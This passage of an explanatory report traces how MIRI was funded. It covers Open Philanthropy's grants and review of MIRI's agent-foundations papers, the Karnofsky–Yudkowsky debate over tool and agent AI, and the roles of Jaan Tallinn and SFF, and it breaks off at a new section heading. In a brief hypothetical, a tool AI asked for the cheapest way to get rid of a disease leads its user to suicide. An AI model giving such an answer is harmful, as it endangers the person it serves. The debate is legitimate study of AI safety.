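# How MIRI was funded after Open Philanthropy's grants ended, and the part played by Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

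## Who are MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in practically every field. Its largest funder, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made its last large grant to MIRI in 2020. People often say that MIRI has since relied on the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises much of his giving. MIRI's sources of funding after 2020 matter because it now campaigns for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, and a donor who supplies most of a small organisation's income may be able to decide what it does or whether it survives.

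### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was first called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That is close to the opposite of its present aim. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that making such a machine share human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, which the field later named alignment.

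MIRI now has two main teams, according to its appeal for donations (MIRI, 2025). The communications team has roughly seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It spent most of 2025 on the two men's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Technical Governance Team studies how governments could monitor, limit or halt AI development, and has drafted an international agreement for that purpose. MIRI also still does a little technical alignment research. It spent between $5.4M and $7.7M a year from 2019 to 2024, which is modest by the standards of the AI industry.

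Most of MIRI's research between 2013 and 2018 was mathematical work that it calls agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had to judge this work when it first considered a grant. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and MIRI wanted to work out how an ideal agent should reason, decide and stay reliable, before anyone knew how to build one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare this approach to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfect chess by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea of it before they could explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence, because they thought that when mistakes could kill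 people, some of the theory has to come before the application.

One of their problems is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit is uncertain about it but could settle it by thinking alone, whereas they would have to look at a tossed coin to learn how it fell.

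Ordinary probability theory has no room for this second kind of uncertainty. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A:

if A ⇒ B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be the claim about the digit. If the digit is a 7, then A implies B, because in logic anything implies a mathematical truth. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the probability must be zero by the same argument. Most people would instead say about 10%, since there are ten possible digits and no known reason to favour one, but that answer is never allowed under the theory.

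*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that arrives at a probability of 10% for claims such as "this digit is a 7", if the digits are far enough along and hard to predict. It treats each mathematical claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and treats the reasoner's probability as the share's price. Roughly, the reasoner is doing well if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and can bear only a limited loss can make unlimited profits from these prices. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader could sell it a share for each digit, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and gain 40 cents a share on average, indefinitely. A price near 10 cents removes that profit.

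Garrabrant and his co-authors, all then at MIRI, proved that many other desirable habits of reasoning follow from passing the same test. They also called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes a great deal of computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Soares and Fallenstein included other problems of this kind on the agenda. One was what a program should do when it faces an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The copy will do whatever the program does, yet a program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and so betrays it. Another was how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance. Open Philanthropy doubted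 how much such results would help anyone make a real AI system safe.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for unusually cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and later of the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

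Good Ventures holds the money but has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible recipients and recommend grants, and Good Ventures funds most of them, so an Open Philanthropy grant is usually Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Moskovitz can also give without a recommendation from those staff, which is one reason to count him and Open Philanthropy separately when adding up who supported MIRI.

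On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the change as a move from serving one couple to advising many donors. It said it had directed over $100M from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. It made all of its large grants to MIRI under its old name.

### Jaan Tallinn

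Tallinn helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and co-founded Skype in 2003. After eBay bought Skype in 2005, he sold his shares. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Tallinn invested the proceeds in European technology start-ups, including the AI company DeepMind, which Google later bought. It also cites an estimate that he was worth $900M in 2019. By 2020 he held most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. He told Kahn that he preferred to donate the coins directly, because if he sold them first he would owe capital gains tax and have less to give.

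Tallinn's worry about AI seems to predate his investment in DeepMind, to which Kahn traces it. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* recounts that Tallinn came across one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, wrote a program to collect the rest of his writings, and spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky, and the two talked for four hours in a café in Millbrae, California, around 2009, before DeepMind existed. Tallinn afterwards gave the institute $5,000. He went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. MIRI was one of the first groups he supported, and by 2018 he was spreading his donations over 11 groups with different approaches to AI safety.

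### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund", mostly recommends grants for wealthy donors to pay rather than giving out its own money. Organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival apply to it, and a changing group of independent assessors evaluates them using the S-process, a method that turns the assessors' numerical judgements into a sum for each applicant. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former MIRI research fellow who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. Its first money, about $2M in 2019, came from Tallinn through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another nonprofit that Critch had co-founded.

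Tallinn has remained the main donor. SFF's public list names a source for every grant, and most entries since 2020 name only Tallinn. Other sources appear occasionally, such as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Future of Life Institute. In the main round of 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second large funder. An "SFF grant" is therefore usually a grant from Tallinn, but he also gives outside SFF, and SFF also distributes other donors' money. MIRI's own list of donors shows Tallinn and SFF separately.

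### Kinds of money

General support is money that an organisation may spend as it sees fit, whether on salaries, rent or a project the donor doesn't know about. Any count of who paid for MIRI's own work should begin with general support.

A pass-through grant goes to MIRI but pays for somebody else's work. Small research projects often have no legal charity of their own, so an established charity hosts them, receives the donation and spends it on the project. SFF's list has one column for the organisation that a grant supports and another for the "receiving charity". In the second round of 2022, for instance, Tallinn gave $546,000 for AI Impacts, a research project that MIRI hosted, and the list names MIRI only as the receiving charity. MIRI is also only the receiving charity for grants to the Eisenstat Research Program, another separately funded project. Adding up every row that names MIRI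 would therefore include a good deal of money that MIRI could not use for itself.

SFF's 2025 award to MIRI was entirely a matching pledge, worth up to $1,607,000. MIRI received one dollar from the pledge for each dollar that other donors gave by the end of 2025, up to that limit. If they had given $500,000, MIRI would have received only $500,000 from the pledge.

A time-restricted gift is one the recipient may spend only in periods set by the donor. For example, a donor might give $6M at once and allow the organisation to spend $2M in each of the next three years. The accounts can show the full $6M as income in the first year, so income looks high that year and low in the next two, even though the organisation can spend the same amount of the gift in each.

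MIRI aims to hold enough reserves to cover two years' spending, or $16M based on its median forecast of $8M for 2026. Reserves let an organisation hire people for long projects and keep operating through years when it receives little. MIRI credits the support it received in 2020 and 2021 for its going six years without a fundraiser before its appeal in late 2025. Because a 2021 gift may still have been paying salaries in 2024, a list of grants by year is a poor guide to who paid that year's salaries.

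### How MIRI was funded before 2016

Before Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016, MIRI was funded by many small donors and a few rich ones. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, in the version of 30 April 2026, counts 4,872 contributors over the institute's history. It names fewer than 200 of them, the people and organizations that have given $5,000 or more and agreed to be listed. Many are individuals who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 in total, including Soares, who gave $33,230. The list gives totals without dates, so it doesn't show exactly how much MIRI received before 2016.

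The biggest early backer on MIRI's list is the Thiel Foundation, the charity of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, with $1,627,000. Popular Science put its giving at $1.6M in late 2018, so nearly all of the money had arrived by then, and MIRI now lists the foundation among its past supporters. The same article reported that Tallinn had given a little over $600,000 in the nine years after his first donation, less than 40% of the foundation's total. His direct gifts on MIRI's list have since risen to $1,631,447, a few thousand dollars more than the foundation's.

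These sums were large for MIRI at the time, but everything the Thiel Foundation ever gave it would have covered less than four months of its spending in 2022, the year it spent least between 2019 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's total on the same list is $15,925,143, nearly ten times Thiel's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had earlier published a long essay criticizing MIRI while he was at GiveWell. The entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the essay to 11 May 2012.

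### Main events, 2012 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| December 2014 | MIRI publishes its technical research agenda |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to MIRI |
| 2019 | SFF begins work |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy makes its last large grant to MIRI |
| 2021 | Two cryptocurrency gifts bring MIRI about $20M |
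| 2023 | MIRI shifts much of its effort to public communication |
| 2024 | MIRI starts its technical governance programme |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| December 2025 | MIRI completes its first fundraiser in six years |
| Early 2026 | Moskovitz gives MIRI $10M |

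## Why did Open Philanthropy doubt MIRI's research, and why did it fund MIRI anyway?

When Open Philanthropy announced its first grant to MIRI in 2016, its staff explained at length why they doubted the research that the grant would fund. Holden Karnofsky had held similar doubts since before Open Philanthropy existed. In June 2010, he wrote on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010) that AI carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was not a strong opportunity for donors. He gave his reasons more fully in May 2012.

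### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky answered that GiveWell would not recommend it and that donors would probably do more for the institute's own mission by withholding money than by giving it.

He first summarised the argument he rejected. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody might build a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would probably have a utility function, a mathematical measure of how good each outcome is, and would reshape the world to maximise that measure. People could not stop it, so their future would depend on whether the measure matched what humans want. The institute called an AI with matching goals "Friendly" and wanted a theory of how to build one before anybody built an AI without such goals.

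Karnofsky thought that even a successful theory would leave most of the danger. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on an AI that it had formally argued was Friendly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He quoted an online commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers have spent decades proving their schemes secure and still discover that a proof was wrong, or that they had proved the wrong thing. Complex plans usually fail if nobody can test and correct them along the way, and by the institute's own account one small error here could be fatal.

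He thought there was a safer kind of AI, which the institute had ignored. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it or not. Karnofsky called software like this a tool and contrasted it with an agent:

- Tool: calculate which action would score highest on some measure, then describe that action and its likely results to the user.
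- Agent: calculate which action would score highest, then carry it out.

Karnofsky argued that in nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. A very intelligent tool would have no goals of its own and no reason to trick anyone. People could use it to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary. The institute seemed to assume that any advanced AI had to be an agent. Karnofsky thought this assumption encouraged people to build the more dangerous design, so if the institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase it.

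Karnofsky also thought the theory would be useful only in a very particular future. As specialised programs improved, they might change the world, or people's understanding of AI, so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He had already made this point to Jaan Tallinn in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. When Tallinn admitted that nobody knew how long it would be before such research was needed, Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

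Karnofsky criticised the institute itself nearly as strongly. It had few impressive endorsements. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it, and they spent more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI theory. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. He called this a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone is persuaded to give money by the promise of an enormous reward at a minute probability. The institute's leading figures also rejected the argument. Karnofsky still thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, and he planned to study it further. He also offered to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

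### What Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser replied

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the point about tools a month later. He argued that "just show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but very hard to program. There are far too many possible plans to check one by one, so a tool would need much the same machinery as an agent for modelling the world and searching for good plans. People might also be unable to check its answers. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, they might have to trust its prediction that the protein would fold correctly.

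A tool could also do harm through its answers alone. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which someone asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost.

Yudkowsky denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing tools. AI researchers had proposed many "obvious" ways to make AI safe, and pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not settled on tools. Most software also doesn't wait for a person's approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. He thought that judging whether a tool was really safer than an agent would take specialists, and that the institute existed to employ them.

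Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, published a longer reply in July. He added that even if the first six teams to develop advanced AI built only tools, a seventh could build an agent, because agents are powerful. He accepted much of the criticism of the organisation. In a comment under Karnofsky's essay, he listed recent improvements, including a strategic plan, a donor database and regular checks on the bank accounts by three or four people. He wrote that many of these came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. The institute had not needed more money to make them earlier, and he blamed the delay on "a gap in general rationality".

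Karnofsky still thought the institute's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development. He also thought its leaders had made their case harder to prove, because they now said the institute would do whatever reduced the risk from AI. Outsiders could check the progress of a group developing one specific theory, but with this broader aim, donors had less to check and needed more confidence in the people running the institute.

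The two sides kept talking. Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded a conversation that October between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about MIRI's strategy. Its staff later said that their informal talks with MIRI had helped persuade them to investigate AI risk and then to make it one of their main causes. By 2016 they were ready to fund work on AI risk, but few organisations worked on it full-time. MIRI had by then made mathematical research its main activity, so Open Philanthropy now had papers to judge.

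### How the 2016 review worked

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation with help from his colleague Daniel Dewey. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

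Four technical advisers worked on the review: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and kept their names secret. None of the eight saw the logical induction result, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it after hearing a presentation.

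| Work reviewed | Outside reviews | Inside reviews | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection (2015) | 1 | 2 | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors (2015 draft) | 2 | 2 | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence (2016) | 2 | 2 | Mostly unexcited |
| Learning with unbounded delays (2016) | 2 | 2 | Easy to reproduce, with gaps in the proofs |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | 0 | 2 | Open Philanthropy reserved judgement |

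The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, reproduced an email in which Beckstead explained the plan. The outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to obtain, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of how to reason when there is no time to work everything out. Beckstead did not want them to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. He left that to the advisers, who would also judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own agenda.

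Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked to MIRI's staff many times. After the reviews came in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss them.

### Was the work technically good?

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The ratings vary widely between papers.

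The reflection paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, deals with a program that has to decide whether to install a new version of itself, perhaps by requiring a proof that the new version is safe. Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot fully verify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL, a formal logic in which software can check proofs, and built a system in which each version makes slightly stronger assumptions than the one it approves. A program that starts with stronger assumptions can therefore approve a longer chain of successors, but not an endless one.

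The outside reviewer thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, although any of them could probably finish it in well under a year. The reviewer called the results an important milestone but pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

The inductive coherence paper was less popular. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that gradually come to fit the logical relations between them. One outside reviewer thought the theorems correct but not very interesting. The method is extremely slow, and a person who stopped it early would probably be unable to tell how close its estimate was to the final one. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and called the researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". The other outside reviewer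 wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

The harshest reviews went to the paper on learning with delays, which is about predicting the results of computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the results "in a day or two". The other thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor could reproduce them in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. This second reviewer also found problems in the central proof and could not confirm the result, but suspected that MIRI could repair it. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The same reviewer had asked why MIRI did not simply use a standard forecasting method, but Soares pointed to an example in the paper designed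 to show that this method fails.

Open Philanthropy described the work overall as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the reflection paper as a notable exception. Its staff asked its advisers how much the papers amounted to in total, and summarised the answer by comparing the reviewed work to the likely output of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". The advisers thought that a student with a supervisor would produce substantially more in that time. The comparison covers only the work under review, and the outside academics had no part in it.

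### Would the work make AI safer?

Two advisers read the reflection paper. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected advanced AI to reason mainly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. Such a system might never run into Gödel's obstacle. The other adviser rated the paper about as promising as other safety research. Like the first, this adviser expected that developers would train AI systems to reason well and would have to test how reliable they were, but thought others could reasonably disagree.

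The adviser who reviewed the inductive coherence paper distinguished between reasoning well and being safe. A system that misses a pattern may be safe if it is suitably unsure of its conclusions. A system could meet MIRI's standard and still be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct any mistake after more computation, but real systems have to act before then.

The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still called its low opinion of the agenda's usefulness "particularly tentative".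 Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

Soares agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for it, which made it the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out everything its knowledge implies. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without understanding the principles by which it reasons. He expected this to be much harder than the advisers did. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first, and checking the proofs could not settle either question.

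### How much could the review show?

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. For three of the four written papers, Soares thought the most likely outside verdict was "meh", with probabilities between 57% and 65%. He was right about the general tone, but he gave the reflection paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it received the best one. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delay paper's result incorrect, and one reviewer came close to doing so.

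MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time to discuss the work enough with its researchers. If that was true, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from their lack of enthusiasm. Yudkowsky had said in advance that he expected the ideas that would eventually make AI safe to be simple enough for a reviewer to think "Oh I could have thought of that", and that he regarded MIRI's most difficult proofs as signs that it was still confused.

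Theoretical research may well progress like this, but a donor who accepts Yudkowsky's account has almost no way to recognise failure, because neither an easy result nor a difficult one would count against MIRI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged MIRI's warning and said it saw no compelling alternative other than the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

The choice of papers also weakened the review. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new employee might contribute. The review left out a paper from Soares's own top five, a game theory paper about players who learn to predict one another. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than he gave any of the papers the reviewers read. Four of the five items reviewed were about logical uncertainty, so the reviewers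 could learn little from them about MIRI's progress on its other problems, such as how a program should act when it faces a copy of itself.

The reviews are fairly good evidence that most of these papers, read on their own, did not impress competent computer scientists. They are weaker evidence for Open Philanthropy's conclusion that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its whole agenda.

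Beckstead had not asked the outside academics whether the agenda could reduce the risk from AI, so the conclusion that it had little potential to do so rested on the opinions of four advisers and a few staff. They had thought about the question a lot, but they were not considering it for the first time. Amodei and Beckstead had both read a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 essay, although Karnofsky noted that this did not mean they agreed with it. Christiano had written research with MIRI's staff, which was one reason Open Philanthropy avoided older papers.

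### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could make a case for any grant between nothing and $1.5M a year. Two years at the top figure would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. The staff decided against this mainly because they doubted the research, and recommended $500,000 for one year.

MIRI did not need the grant to survive. Its budget was about $2M a year, it had at least $2.4M in reserve, and it expected other income to cover most or all of its costs in 2016.

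Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because its staff did not fully trust their own assessment. MIRI had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years when few others did, and it was hard to find people who were clearly qualified to judge its research. If the work was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable, especially as traditional funders were unlikely to support it. Karnofsky had rejected a similar argument in 2012, that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. But the staff now thought there was a realistic chance that they had underrated MIRI, and they limited the size of the grant and the time before they would reconsider it.

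Open Philanthropy also valued things about MIRI that had little to do with its recent papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give an AI human values since 2001, when the subject got little attention, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had given substantial early help to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to SPARC, a summer programme for talented school students. The staff expected MIRI to bring more technical people into the field. They also thought it useful to have some researchers who were unusually pessimistic and looked for ways standard safety methods could fail.

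A smaller part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's staff also hoped that MIRI's research would improve, since MIRI had announced a second agenda in May 2016 that was closer to mainstream machine learning. They had not reviewed this agenda thoroughly because MIRI had done very little work on it.

They also thought that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem it was trying to publicise. Another concern was that only one of its researchers, the recently hired Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning.

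The staff chose the sum that they felt would best signal their attitude. It was similar to what they expected to give good academic researchers in the same field, but they stressed that they did not value MIRI's research alone that highly. They said there was a strong chance they would renew the grant after a year. They planned to reassess MIRI more deeply after two years, when it would probably need a stronger case for the relevance of its theory, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new achievement.

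The grant was the largest MIRI had ever received and its second-largest single contribution of any kind (MIRI, 2016). Together with a recent $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, it would help MIRI double its research team again, as long as other donors kept giving. Soares called the reviews a valuable record of expert opinion. He even agreed with "pretty much all" of the review by the outsider who thought a graduate student could derive the delay paper's results in a day or two.

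### Why the 2017 grant was so much larger

Open Philanthropy changed its position largely because of logical induction, the result that no outside academic had reviewed in 2016. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. In the long run, these probabilities fit both the logical relations between the claims and any statistical patterns in them, such as how often each digit appears in π.

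Soares said two of the papers in the 2016 review had led to this result. The inductive coherence paper covered only logical relations and the delay paper only patterns, and their simple methods did not work together. He did not find either paper particularly compelling on its own. The outside reviewers had therefore judged the two papers separately, without seeing the result that was MIRI's main reason to care about them.

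In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75M over three years. That was $1.25M a year, two and a half times the rate of the first grant and close to the $1.5M a year it had turned down in 2016. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing its support sooner than it had expected. The first reason was a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The researcher had an outstanding reputation in the field, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them just as highly. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. The second reason was that it had since made several more grants for work on AI risk, so a large grant to MIRI was less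 likely to look like a special endorsement.

One favourable review is weak support for so large an increase, since about a dozen people had already read MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy and one enthusiast among that many would not be surprising. But Open Philanthropy was betting that unusual research might prove extremely valuable, and for such a bet the favourable opinion of one excellent judge may matter more than the average opinion. Its staff also said that they would not generally give a comparable grant to any lab because of a single review. In MIRI's case they also considered the merits they had already seen in 2016, including its distinctive views and its long history of work on the problem.

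The new review eased doubts about MIRI's technical ability more than doubts about whether its research would make AI safer. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left the staff sceptical of the research's value, but the staff now saw a much more robust case that it had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. When Open Philanthropy added to this support in 2019, it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before.

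## How did Open Philanthropy's grants grow, and why did they stop?

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI more than twice as much general support in 2019 and 2020 as in the previous three years, and then the grants stopped. Open Philanthropy's staff had explained the 2016 and 2017 grants at length, but they published only a few sentences about the two grants in 2019 and 2020, and apparently nothing about why they stopped.

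### How a committee came to set the figure

Open Philanthropy normally had one programme officer investigate an organisation and recommend a sum. By early 2019 it was trying another method for several of its largest recipients in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy set up a small group, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. That April, MIRI (2019) announced a grant from the committee's first round.

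The members were Open Philanthropy staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations well. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how they worked but names none of them. They read material that the organisations had sent in and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could put to good use. Each member then wrote down how they would divide a fixed budget between the organisations. They could also vote to save part of the budget for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get each organisation's grant:

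grant = (sum of all members' votes for the organisation) ÷ (number of members).

Suppose three members each propose how to divide $10M. One would give MIRI $1M, another $2M and the third $6M. MIRI would receive the average, $3M, although two members think that is too much. Under a majority vote, it would receive $2M, since only one member wanted to give more. If all three had to agree, it would receive $1M.

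Averaging therefore lets one enthusiastic member raise a grant considerably. Open Philanthropy chose it over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. It practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting that many grants would achieve little in the hope that a few would achieve an enormous amount. A committee that needs everyone's agreement tends to turn down the more unusual projects, such as MIRI's research.

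Open Philanthropy said it wanted help because, as its recipients grew, its staff found it hard to decide how much each should get. They also felt that they did not understand each organisation well enough to hold it to account, given how much of its funding they supplied. They thought other donors sometimes assumed that they had investigated these organisations more deeply than they had. A donor who saw MIRI's grants grow, for example, might have concluded that Open Philanthropy had looked again at MIRI's research and changed its mind.

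Outsiders also have much less to read about the committee's decisions than about the 2016 review. The web pages for the 2019 and 2020 grants are a few sentences long, and the committee's members reviewed them but did not write them. Each member had also compared MIRI with other organisations instead of judging it alone. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's share grew because the members thought better of it, because the other organisations needed less, or because the whole budget was bigger.

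### The grants of 2019 and 2020

The committee's first grant to MIRI, in February 2019, was $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November, bringing the total to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives no reason for the addition. MIRI planned to spend the grant on alignment research, a summer programme for young researchers, internships, and workshops for computer scientists.

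This money came on top of the 2017 grant, which had one $1.25M payment left. MIRI had received $1.4M from Open Philanthropy in 2018 and expected about $2.31M in 2019, before the November addition. MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy had promised only about $1.06M for 2020 and had not yet decided whether to give more.

In February 2020 the committee awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) announced this in April as its largest grant to date. It was also due the second half of the original 2019 award, so it could expect this much for each of 2020 and 2021:

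($7,703,750 + $1,056,250) ÷ 2 = $4,380,000.

That was nearly nine times the rate of the 2016 grant. MIRI now expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget, up from the target of about half in 2017. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit that had passed along Tallinn's first money for SFF, gave MIRI $300,000 that spring, half of what MIRI had expected.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the committee's combined judgements had set the figure and that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The pros and cons therefore cannot explain why the committee's second grant was nearly three times its first. MIRI's growth is probably a large part of the reason, because the committee had to consider how much more money each organisation could use, and MIRI could plainly use a lot. In its appeal for donations at the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had hired eight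 researchers in two years and that a ninth would soon bring the research team to 20. It had spent around $6M that year, above the $4.4M to $5.5M it had forecast, and expected to spend about $6.8M in 2020. It wanted around ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

Better research results are a less likely reason. In the same appeal, Soares told donors that progress in 2019 had been slower than he expected. He felt steadily less confused about the problems MIRI was working on, but was disappointed by how long this had taken and had hoped for more exciting results sooner. MIRI was also keeping most of its work private by then. The committee's members may have seen some of it, but everyone else had fewer new papers to judge than in 2016.

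### The $1.46M that Ben Delo was supposed to pay

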